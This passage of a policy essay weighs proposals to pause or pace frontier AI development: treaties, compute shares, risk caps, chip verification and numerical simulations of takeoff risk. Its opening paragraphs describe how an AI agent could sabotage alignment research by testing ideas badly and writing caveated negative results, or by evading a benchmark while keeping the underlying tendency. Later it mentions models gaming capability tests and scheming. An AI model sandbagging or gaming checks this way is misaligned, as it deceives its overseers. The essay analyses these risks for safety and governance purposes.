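Deliberate sabotage by an AI system could be just as hard to recognise. Carlsmith considers systems that sabotage research or hold back their best efforts. An agent trying to make alignment research fail could test its best ideas badly, abandon them, and write up a negative result with plenty of caveats. The agents in the NeurIPS trial did something similar, apparently out of poor judgement. Kirgis and colleagues could study the logs of a handful of runs in detail, but a company running thousands of projects during a six-month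 pause could not examine each one that closely. Scoring results with a separate program makes sabotage harder, because an agent can't easily fake the score. It could still offer a method that removes the behaviour the benchmark detects but leaves the underlying tendency in place.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suspects that capability research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research. A company can eventually tell from sales whether a model has become more capable, and it can try again after a failure. The success of alignment depends on fallible human judgement, and a failure may be permanent. If so, hard work on automating alignment can't remove this difference.

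The best reply is probably that checking research may be easier than doing it. In the NeurIPS trial, the AI reviewer raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it never approved a draft, and both papers were bad, so nobody knows if it would have recognised a good one. It also listed the fatal faults alongside many minor ones, which didn't help the agents see what mattered. Another reply is that research can make more failures measurable. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, so agents could start working on it. Neither reply covers failures that nobody has noticed, though Chen and colleagues also propose training models to predict them.

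### The part that doesn't speed up

Any part of the work that AI can't speed up will limit the pace of the whole, a principle that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If a share *u* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes *k* times faster, the whole goes

1 / (*u* + (1 − *u*)/*k*)

times faster. If a third of the work can't be sped up and the rest goes ten times faster, the whole goes only 2.5 times faster. A six-month pause then yields 15 months' worth of safety work, not 60. The table gives the yield of a six-month pause, in months' worth of work, for other shares.

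| Share that can't be sped up | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 600 | No limit |
| 5% | 41 | 101 | 120 |
| 10% | 32 | 55 | 60 |
| One third | 15 | 17.6 | 18 |
| Half | 11 | 11.9 | 12 |

If a third of the work stays at its old speed, replacing good AI systems with perfect ones adds only three months' worth of work. To do 60 months' worth of work in six months, a company could leave at most a tenth of it at the old speed, even if AI did the rest instantly. The one-third figure is an assumption, but such bottlenecks do occur. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

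AI can also make research slower to check. Suppose a project takes people 20 days to do and 10 days to check. If AI does the work in 2 days and checking still takes 10, the project takes 12 days instead of 30. But both reviewers in the NeurIPS trial complained that the agents' papers were hard to follow. If bad writing increased the checking time to 15 days, the project would take 17 days, and a six-month pause would yield less than 11 months' worth of work at the pace people work without AI.

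However, the formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. They could choose projects that need less human judgement, such as projects where agents try 150 methods and people study only the best few. This is a good way to use a pause if people already know how to measure the most dangerous failures.

### Whether capabilities speed up as much

Rival developers will also have AI assistants. Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* notes that alignment researchers can use the same coding and machine learning tools as everyone else. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* points out that much alignment research is ordinary engineering, such as debugging code and finding good training data. Better research agents will therefore usually help both alignment research and other AI development.

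Suppose a rival would need six months to catch up without AI help. If AI makes its capability research 2.5 times as fast, it catches up in 2.4 months. A leader whose safety research also goes 2.5 times as fast gets six months' worth done in that time, exactly what it would have got if neither side had used AI. If the rival goes 5 times as fast, the leader gets only three months' worth, and if the rival goes 1.5 times as fast, it gets ten. (The 15 months' worth in the earlier calculation assumes that the rival needs six months even with AI help.)

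Anthropic has published some evidence on how much AI contributes to its research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

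The index measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and gave no other help, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If it did that part ten times as fast, doubled the speed of another 64 percent and didn't help with the remaining 10 percent, research would go about 2.2 times as fast. The index would be the same in both cases. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that there is no standard way to measure this, and that using AI systems to evaluate AI work has its own risks.

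Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". By November, the company had not identified any current model as past this threshold but was still evaluating the data, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It warned in a stock market filing, quoted by thezvi in *AI #193*, that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed earlier accelerations immediately.

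Outsiders can't yet settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticised Anthropic's evidence, pointing out that staff surveys on such questions are unreliable and that AI could speed up research a great deal before it automates all of it.

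Unlike these figures, Anthropic's data on computing power separate safety research from capability research. In one week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of the computing power for AI research and about 12 percent of the portion used for AI-driven research. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, the company counted work that served both purposes equally as capability work, so the true safety shares may be higher. Safety's larger share of AI-driven research could mean that safety researchers rely on AI agents more than their colleagues do, or only that capability research includes huge training runs that involve few agents.

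In a redirected pause, safety research could in principle use all of this computing power, about 17 times as much as before, but a company could not find 17 times as many people able to judge the results. OpenAI has already moved staff to safety work, and some capability researchers could help, but they would need time to learn the subject. A leader that expects to pause would benefit from training reviewers and building tests in advance, so that it doesn't spend the first months of its lead on this.

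## When and how a coalition would pause

A developer that pauses alone can stop only until its rivals catch up. If its rivals pause too, they can all stop for longer without changing their relative positions. But a coalition has to agree on who joins, what starts the pause, what happens to the freed computing power and staff, and how to deal with cheats and outsiders. Proposals since 2023 range from a contract between companies to a treaty lasting decades.

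### A failed test that stops everyone

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that all frontier developers should pause when one of them discovers dangerous capabilities in a model. Each developer would test its models for capabilities such as finding security holes or helping to design biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and not release it. The other developers would then do the same with similar models, which may have similar abilities. They would also restrict access to any such models already on sale and stop publishing related research.

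During the pause, the developer whose model failed isolates it, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes when the models pass a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that started the pause. The developers don't have to agree in advance on when AI will become dangerous, because test results trigger the pause. Each company also has a reason to share safety research, since a failed test at a rival would stop its own work.

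Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a capability must be to start a pause, and which models count as similar. A sensitive test could stop the industry often. If five developers each test four models a year and 2 percent of the tests give a false alarm, the chance of at least one needless pause in a year is about 33 percent. A less sensitive test would miss more dangerous models. Companies might also train their models to pass the tests. A developer in the lead could fake a failed test to hold back its competitors, and one that is behind could do so to gain time to catch up.

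The scheme could rely on public pressure, a contract between developers, separate contracts with a shared auditor, or the law. Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor is the most promising option in the near term and want a legal requirement eventually. A contract between developers would be weaker, because a company could decide that continuing development was worth the penalty for breaking the contract.

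Such a contract might also be illegal. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act both prohibit agreements that restrict competition, and an agreement among leading companies not to build better products would closely resemble one. American courts may not accept the defence that the agreement serves the public. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company make its own commitment without discussing it with the others, and that an auditor pass on news of failed tests. They also advise companies not to retaliate against developers that stay out, which leaves the coalition with little power over those developers. Alaga and Schuett are not antitrust lawyers and recommend getting a legal opinion. A law requiring the pause would largely avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a regulator rather than an agreement among themselves.

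### Four ways to pace American companies

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow all its frontier developers at once. The group calls these tentative, having spent less than a week on them.

The government could order a **full stop** to training by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. This would need little preparation, and companies could keep earning. But chips without customers would sit idle, and none could be used for safety research. Companies could also generate training data in advance and keep making models cheaper to run, so progress might jump when the pause ended. The group sees a full stop as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

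Under a rule setting minimum compute shares, companies would have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Because a regulator would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart, companies would have to publish the code and results of everything in the safety share. A company that did capability research in that share would be paying for work its competitors could use.

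The drawback is that companies might keep their best models and code out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to real systems. The group would let auditors approve exceptions, such as letting a company hide a model's architecture, and would start with a safety share of about 5 percent while working out the details. It would also bar companies from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data from outside, because a company could otherwise have a "customer" produce its training data.

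As an alternative to compute shares, companies could agree not to use an AI model in their research until at least nine months after it finishes training. At the recent pace of about 1.2 points a month on Epoch's index, the models they used for research would be about 11 points behind their newest ones, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A new model would probably reach the public before it could help build its successor, so outsiders would have time to notice if it was scheming. People who doubt that AI will speed up research much could accept this rule, because if they are right, it would slow research only slightly.

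Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. Exemptions for safety research would make that harder and give companies a loophole. Without exemptions, safety researchers would have to use old models too.

Under a cap on risk, the government would set a maximum for each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate that chance. A company that caught a model trying to corrupt its successor could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing the model, whereas a compute share would only slow the company down. The group thinks a risk cap would be the best system if the government ran it well.

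In the group's example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of AI takeover, which the cap reduces to about 40 percent. With three companies, the group sets the cap at roughly 1 percent a month for each. This keeps the total risk near 40 percent if the takeoff still lasts about 18 months, since the risk over 54 company-months is 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42 percent. But if the rules stretch the takeoff to 30 months, the same cap allows a total risk of about 60 percent, and keeping the total at 40 percent would require a cap of about 0.6 percent a month. A monthly cap therefore needs a limit on total risk as well.

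The estimates would also depend on judgement. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Nobody could easily prove that an assessor was biased, whereas an auditor can check whether a company has used 70 percent of its chips to serve customers. METR already assesses risks at several companies, but its risk report gives no probabilities.

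The group is confident that strict pacing should begin by about the time companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin strict pacing now, but all want to try milder rules immediately. One reason not to wait is that AI might pass more dangerous points before everyone agrees that this one has arrived.

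### Whether slowing American companies slows China

The AI Futures Project expects that pacing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because much of China's progress comes from copying American work. But rules that push more computing power towards customers could make distillation easier, unless companies get better at detecting it. If China came close to overtaking anyway, the United States could speed up again. The group thinks domestic rules could gain about a year at most. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) expect an American pause to gain only about six months.

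In 2023 Alaga and Schuett were less worried about China, partly because they thought fear of the Communist Party's reaction left Chinese companies with little incentive to build frontier models. That reason is much weaker now that Chinese companies make many of the best open models. Their other reasons, that America controlled chip exports and that the pauses they had in mind were short, remain more convincing.

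### A ten-year treaty and a longer one

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for delaying superintelligence, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, says that companies would continue to train and sell models below a shared limit on capability. Both governments would raise the limit together until the mid-2030s, then pause at about the level of top human experts and use these systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment.

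Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their proposed treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would prohibit training a model like it, though people could keep using existing ones. Any group of more than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored building. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

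| | Plan A | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | US and China, then other countries with major AI programmes or chip industries | US and China, then as many countries as possible |
| What stops | Progress beyond a shared limit that rises over time | Large training runs and research leading towards superintelligence |
| Length | About a decade, or longer if alignment is unsolved | Possibly decades |
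| Verification | Inspected data centres and published AI research | Tracked chips, inspectors and interviews with researchers |
| Exit | Aligned AI systems take over some government powers and then build superintelligence | Broad agreement that alignment works, after years of successful research |
| Response to cheating | Destroying the cheat's data centres | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

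The difference in length comes mainly from a disagreement about automated alignment research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers, but that a billion honest AI researchers working at 100 times human speed might need only a few years. Scher and colleagues consider relying on AI researchers an irresponsible gamble, because they think early systems are unlikely to be either trustworthy or controllable enough to do useful work. Better evidence on whether people can check AI research would therefore help governments decide which treaty they need.

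Plan A also predicts that a long treaty would collapse. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. By the same account, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If a treaty is likely to break down after a decade or two, its members need to have solved alignment by then, though Plan A lets the pause continue if they haven't. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent, and he estimates that even then the risk of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent.

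The exit conditions of both treaties are vague. Scher and colleagues want experts to agree that alignment methods work, but a few determined sceptics could delay that agreement indefinitely. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that it has no decision procedures. The United States and China could each see everything in the other's data centres and still disagree about whether a model was safe enough to justify raising the limit.

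The MIRI treaty also has a timing problem. It calls for a stop before anyone has trained a system that can substantially automate AI research. Once such a system exists, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as limit new training runs. By August 2026, Claude was already leading a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. A treaty signed now might therefore need something like the nine-month lag.

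### Hidden chips and secret research

A country that wants to cheat needs chips, and large numbers of chips are hard to hide. Plan A estimates that governments could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips through sales records and the heavy power use of data centres. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox write that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

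The equipment doesn't exist yet, though Astral Codex Ten expects it to take only one or two years to develop. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that, by the project's own assessment, core parts of the work have not begun or are behind schedule. He also argues that the treaty couldn't work without trust, because each side would have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware and the people who settle disputes, and hope that inspectors weren't spying.

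Finding chips is easier than controlling the ideas that let developers do more with them. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 1 percent of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in about four and a half years. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. This is one reason Plan A can expect a secret project with the missing 1.5 percent of chips to take more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. But a single discovery could shorten any such timeline. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, delivered roughly two years' worth of progress on its own.

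Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of secret research.

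Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach and requires developers to publish their AI research. Publication would spread safety methods, discourage companies from investing in discoveries they couldn't keep to themselves, and help outsiders find dangerous practices. Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that somebody might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. One suggested letting only researchers with security clearance see advanced work, and having the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then know the dangerous algorithm, and either could run it in secret.

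Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could stay confident that limits on computing power were being followed for at least a few years, and possibly a fair amount longer. He is much less confident about decades, because the surveillance needed to rule out secret research anywhere in the world would itself be frightening.

### What happens if the treaty collapses

A treaty that fails could leave the world in more danger than no treaty at all. In Plan A, governments pause software progress but let the number of chips grow. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that total computing power would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Using the AI Futures Project's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes runaway AI progress about five times as fast, it concludes that a race would go 25 times as fast if it resumed in 2033 and about 600 times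 as fast if it resumed in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year before the treaty would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other regularly sent them a message to continue. If either country cheated, the other could return it to roughly the computing power it had before the deal.

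Forethought doubts that a government would carry out a threat to destroy a cheating rival's data centres. If China caught the United States cheating and did this, China would expect to lose its own data centres in return. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because the United States could otherwise rebuild quickly. Together these targets might make up most of the economy. A government that hesitated for a few days could be too late, and the cheating country might already have copied its best models to a safe place. The threat therefore deters cheating only if both governments remain convinced that a race would be worse than losing most of their industry.

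Forethought would rather freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this approach proved unsafe, but would find it very hard to scrap data centres and factories that people depended on. However, secret projects can steal better software more easily than hardware. More chips might also let developers use large models whose reasoning people can read, instead of smaller ones whose reasoning nobody understands.

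The stockpile of chips matters more if the danger without a treaty is lower. If a race today would almost certainly end in extinction, a faster race later can't be much worse. But if the risk today is 10 percent, a failed treaty could raise it a great deal. Forethought also worries about who would win the later race. The United States would go from having about ten times China's computing power before the deal to less than twice as much in 2040, and China would have had access to all the published algorithms. Forethought is still broadly sympathetic to Plan A.

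### How much delay is worth having

Even a pause that everyone obeyed would delay the benefits of safe and powerful AI, which might cure diseases and prevent other catastrophes. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, offers a simple way to weigh this delay against the reduction in AI risk. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1 percent annual chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points for someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival, or about 1 percentage point for someone who cares mainly about people alive today.

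Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 percent and each year of research removes a tenth of what remains. The first year of delay lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. The yearly reduction falls below 0.75 points after ten years and below 0.1 points after 29. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore differ by about two decades on how long to wait, if one considers another year worthwhile only when it lowers the risk by at least 0.75 points and the other would accept 0.1.

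Carlsmith concludes that a wise and well-coordinated civilisation would probably delay superintelligence by at least a few years. He doesn't think such a civilisation should demand a formal proof of safety before continuing, because waiting has its own risks. He also prefers a series of decisions, one at each new level of capability, to a single pause after which the race resumes as before.

Someone has to approve each of those decisions. Within one country, a company can show a regulator why its next system is safe, and the regulator can keep the company's secrets, much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. Between rival countries this is much harder, because if the United States had to explain its methods to an international body with Chinese staff, it would expect China to learn them. The governments could share all their methods, but the leader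 would give up its advantage, perhaps to an authoritarian rival. They could also put all AI development into one joint project, but this would concentrate power.

Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people could control an aligned superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* separates the direct effect of chip controls, which might be a price increase of a few percent, from the powers a government takes to enforce them. Cocaine bans, for instance, led to no-knock raids and street searches. Counting chips in large data centres probably requires much less intrusion, but restricting what researchers may discuss could require more.

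### Pledges and limits in 2026

Companies and governments took several joint steps in 2026, but none of the main ones set a binding limit on how fast anyone could develop AI. The July employee statement asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing, but didn't ask anyone to start using them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, counted more than 1,300 signatures and noted that the statement gave no specific evidence that AI research is close to full automation, that this would be dangerous, or that pacing is a good response.

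In September Dario Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside frontier companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Evaluators could make progress harder to hide, which helps firms sustain a slower pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but admitting them does not require a company to slow down.

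Later that month President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes provisions for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Still, it gives government backing to the use of outside auditors, whom most of the pacing proposals need.

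The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on advanced AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents as well, with the next exchange due by November. This gives the two governments a place to negotiate, but neither promised to limit its companies. IFP recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify compliance.

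### Who might gain from a pause

The companies that support pacing could also profit from it. Under a full stop, they could keep selling their current models without paying for new training runs to keep up with each other. Whether newcomers could challenge them depends on the rule. A limit on capability lets smaller developers catch up, which Kokotajlo wants because it would leave many companies selling similar systems. Limiting each company to the same percentage of its compute for research protects the largest companies more, since 5 percent of a huge supply of chips supports far more research than 5 percent of a small one.

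IFP is more concerned about losing the benefits of AI, including economic growth and new medicines, and considers "pacing" too vague a word to guide policy. It proposes an "if-then" approach, in which the government would set thresholds by specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe harm, and would act only if companies crossed them. It would then encourage those companies to move computing power and staff to safety research, defences against misuse, or new uses of existing models. Under this approach, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

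For now, IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless. They include at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, a data centre built to test verification methods, and tighter chip controls to lengthen the American lead. IFP also thinks preparation would reduce the risk that an accident leads to a panicked response, such as a general ban on new data centres.

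Sceptics can accept this approach more easily than a treaty, because they can agree to a threshold that they expect nobody to reach. But IFP doesn't say where the thresholds should be. The government would also have to notice quickly when a company crossed one, and even Anthropic has sometimes been slow to notice accelerations in its own research.

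## Numerical simulations of pauses and compute rules

Simulations can estimate how long a pause would have to last, how much danger would remain and what customers would lose, but the existing ones all start from judgements. Their main inputs come from the AI Futures Project. Its illustrative figures are an 18-month takeoff period, from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at almost all mental work, and a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, which a risk cap would cut to about 40 percent. It also guesses that China would need a year to catch up.

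Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model on these guesses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) and three companion papers. All four are working papers from October and November 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports checking all of Claude's output. The papers share most of their assumptions, so they aren't independent evidence for one another.

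### Three uses of compute and two kinds of danger

In the model, a company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, with shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent at full speed. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does. Better AI also speeds up research, so progress accelerates, and the second half of the rise in capability takes only the last three months. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls within those months.

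State hazard comes from keeping a model in use, and it adds up month by month at a rate that depends on the model's capability. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how fast. The monthly hazard is

(state hazard + step hazard × pace) × exp(−*S*),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues.

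Slowing down without learning anything increases the total hazard. If a model in use adds 0.01 of hazard a month and the advance to the next model adds 0.1 however long it takes, the total is 0.2 for a 10-month advance and 0.3 for a 20-month one. Safety research in the extra time can more than offset this increase by raising *S*, which lowers both kinds of hazard at every later stage.

### Six halvings in thirty months

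Gan examines whether a government could guarantee both that danger will never exceed a monthly limit and that no capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The limit is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the limit. At that rate, the average wait for a catastrophe would be about 11 days.

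To reduce the hazard 57-fold, safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes

5.8 × 2.9 ≈ 17 months.

Development takes 18 months at full speed and the permitted delay adds 12, so the government has 30 months. That appears to be enough time, but the sum is only a minimum. It leaves no computing power for development and does not account for step hazard.

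The calculation is more useful for showing when both promises cannot be kept. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the same work takes 34 months. Below about 57 percent of the assumed productivity, no plan can keep both promises. Doubling the permitted danger removes only one of the required halvings, which lowers the required productivity from about 57 to about 47 percent.

Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so Gan infers the rate from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause with 5 percent of computing power devoted to safety, which implies that each month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Putting all computing power into safety makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half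 of ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing power and that the other half has diminishing returns.

The answer depends on the AI Futures Project's guess of 40 percent. If the guess had been 60 percent, refitting the model with the same limit would raise the minimum from 17 months to about 31.5, and the promises would be impossible to keep. The limit isn't independent evidence either, because Gan set it at the level that one way of complying could just meet with a year's delay. That choice guaranteed that the assumed productivity would be high enough.

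### Safety first, then development with more chips

To keep both promises, Gan's plan is for the company to do safety research first and then follow its original development path. For 12 months it puts all its computing power into safety. By the end of that time its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original 18-month path with 12.5 percent of it instead of 50 percent. The other 87.5 percent can go to safety research, and every capability arrives exactly a year later than it would have.

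This plan needs about 6.8 halvings, one more than the minimum, because step hazard doubles the danger once development resumes. The plan keeps the danger below the limit if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At that productivity, a halving takes about 4.3 months when all computing power goes to safety. The company gets 2.8 halvings from the first year and 4 from the next 18 months. An 8 percent risk of catastrophe remains. If safety research is between 57 and 69 percent as productive as assumed, Gan's results don't establish whether any plan would work.

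The company could give customers some of the spare computing power if safety research is productive enough. The table compares three versions of the plan.

| Version | Productivity needed | Two-year services lost | Five-year services lost | Risk at assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All spare compute to safety | 69% | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| 7.5 months of safety first, then 40% of compute for safety | 100% | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
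| 12 months of safety first, then 5% of compute for safety | 108% | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |

Customers get nothing for 30 months in the first version. The five-year loss is only 13 percent because the company has far more computing power and much better models in the later years. It is hard to see how a company with no customers could pay to double its computing power every six months. Gan assumes the growth is automatic and lists this assumption as a limitation.

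The plan also assumes that safety lessons from the first models still apply to much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, the company can keep to the limit only if safety research is more productive than Gan assumes.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

A gentler plan keeps capability research at full speed and moves computing power from serving customers to safety research. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), this lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent if customers give up 11.5 percent of their services during the takeoff period. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Customers should give up a larger share early on, because safety knowledge gained early protects more of what follows and computing power is worth less to customers while models are weak.

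For the same loss to customers, the best rule that also slows research would lower the risk by less than one additional percentage point. Slowing research delays the end of the takeoff period, after which the company would no longer need computing power for capability research and could offer it to customers. If customers could use less than 63.5 percent of all computing power at that point, they would lose less from the delay, and diverting computing power from research would hurt them less than diverting it from their own use.

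Taking computing power from research also becomes better than taking it from customers when research starts with more than about 64 percent of the total, because the same cut then causes less delay. Gan notes that, according to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. The case for taking computing power from customers may therefore not apply to that company.

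### When to start a pause

A month's pause removes some of the danger ahead but adds a month of state hazard from the current model. In Gan's model its value is

(rate at which research removes later hazard) × (total hazard still ahead) − (monthly hazard of waiting).

At the start of the takeoff period, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, where 1.386 is the total hazard that corresponds to a 75 percent risk. By month 16, a pause with the usual 5 percent for safety adds more danger than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little development left that new knowledge could make safer.

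The table shows the best time to start a 12-month pause in which the computing power for capability research goes to safety.

| Productivity of safety research as AI improves | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start | Risk if started at once | Risk at best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
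| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Greenblatt and Larsen would pause later, at the handoff threshold, to get more safety work out of each month. But in Gan's formula, pausing immediately keeps the risk within about a percentage point of the lowest achievable, even if productivity rises tenfold, as long as early knowledge stays useful. This is because a year of safety research at the start already removes nearly nine-tenths of the later danger, so better research can remove little more. If early research removes much less than that, waiting becomes more attractive.

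The AI Futures Project also expects time to be most valuable late in the takeoff period, when smarter AI systems can help with alignment and governance. It has its own simulation, the AI Futures Model, and reports that fixed compute shares add most of their extra time at lower levels of capability, which it considers a disadvantage. Banning companies from using their newest models for research would allow faster progress early on and slow it more near the end than fixed shares would.

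In Gan's simulations, slowing down near the end looks much worse because it adds months with the most dangerous models. If safety research had no effect, compute shares that delayed the end of the takeoff period by a year would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, and a restriction on research models that caused the same delay would raise it by 16.8. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower the risk by 4.7 points, because the company would resume with more computing power and pass through the dangerous stages faster. This reduction holds only if, for the same gain in capability, advancing quickly is no more dangerous than advancing slowly.

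The two simulations also differ on whether safety research advances capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that it does so as much as another 5 percent of computing power would, whereas Gan's main model includes no such effect. With Gan's equations, leaving 5 percent of computing power for capability research lengthens the takeoff period from 18 to 33 months. If safety research adds the equivalent of another 5 percent, the takeoff lasts about 28 months. A third of the delay therefore depends on whether auditors can keep capability work out of the computing power reserved for safety.

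### Three companies and one prize

Gan adds competition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. If there is no catastrophe, the companies compete for a prize worth half of the industry's value, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

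A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces total hazard by at least

3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083.

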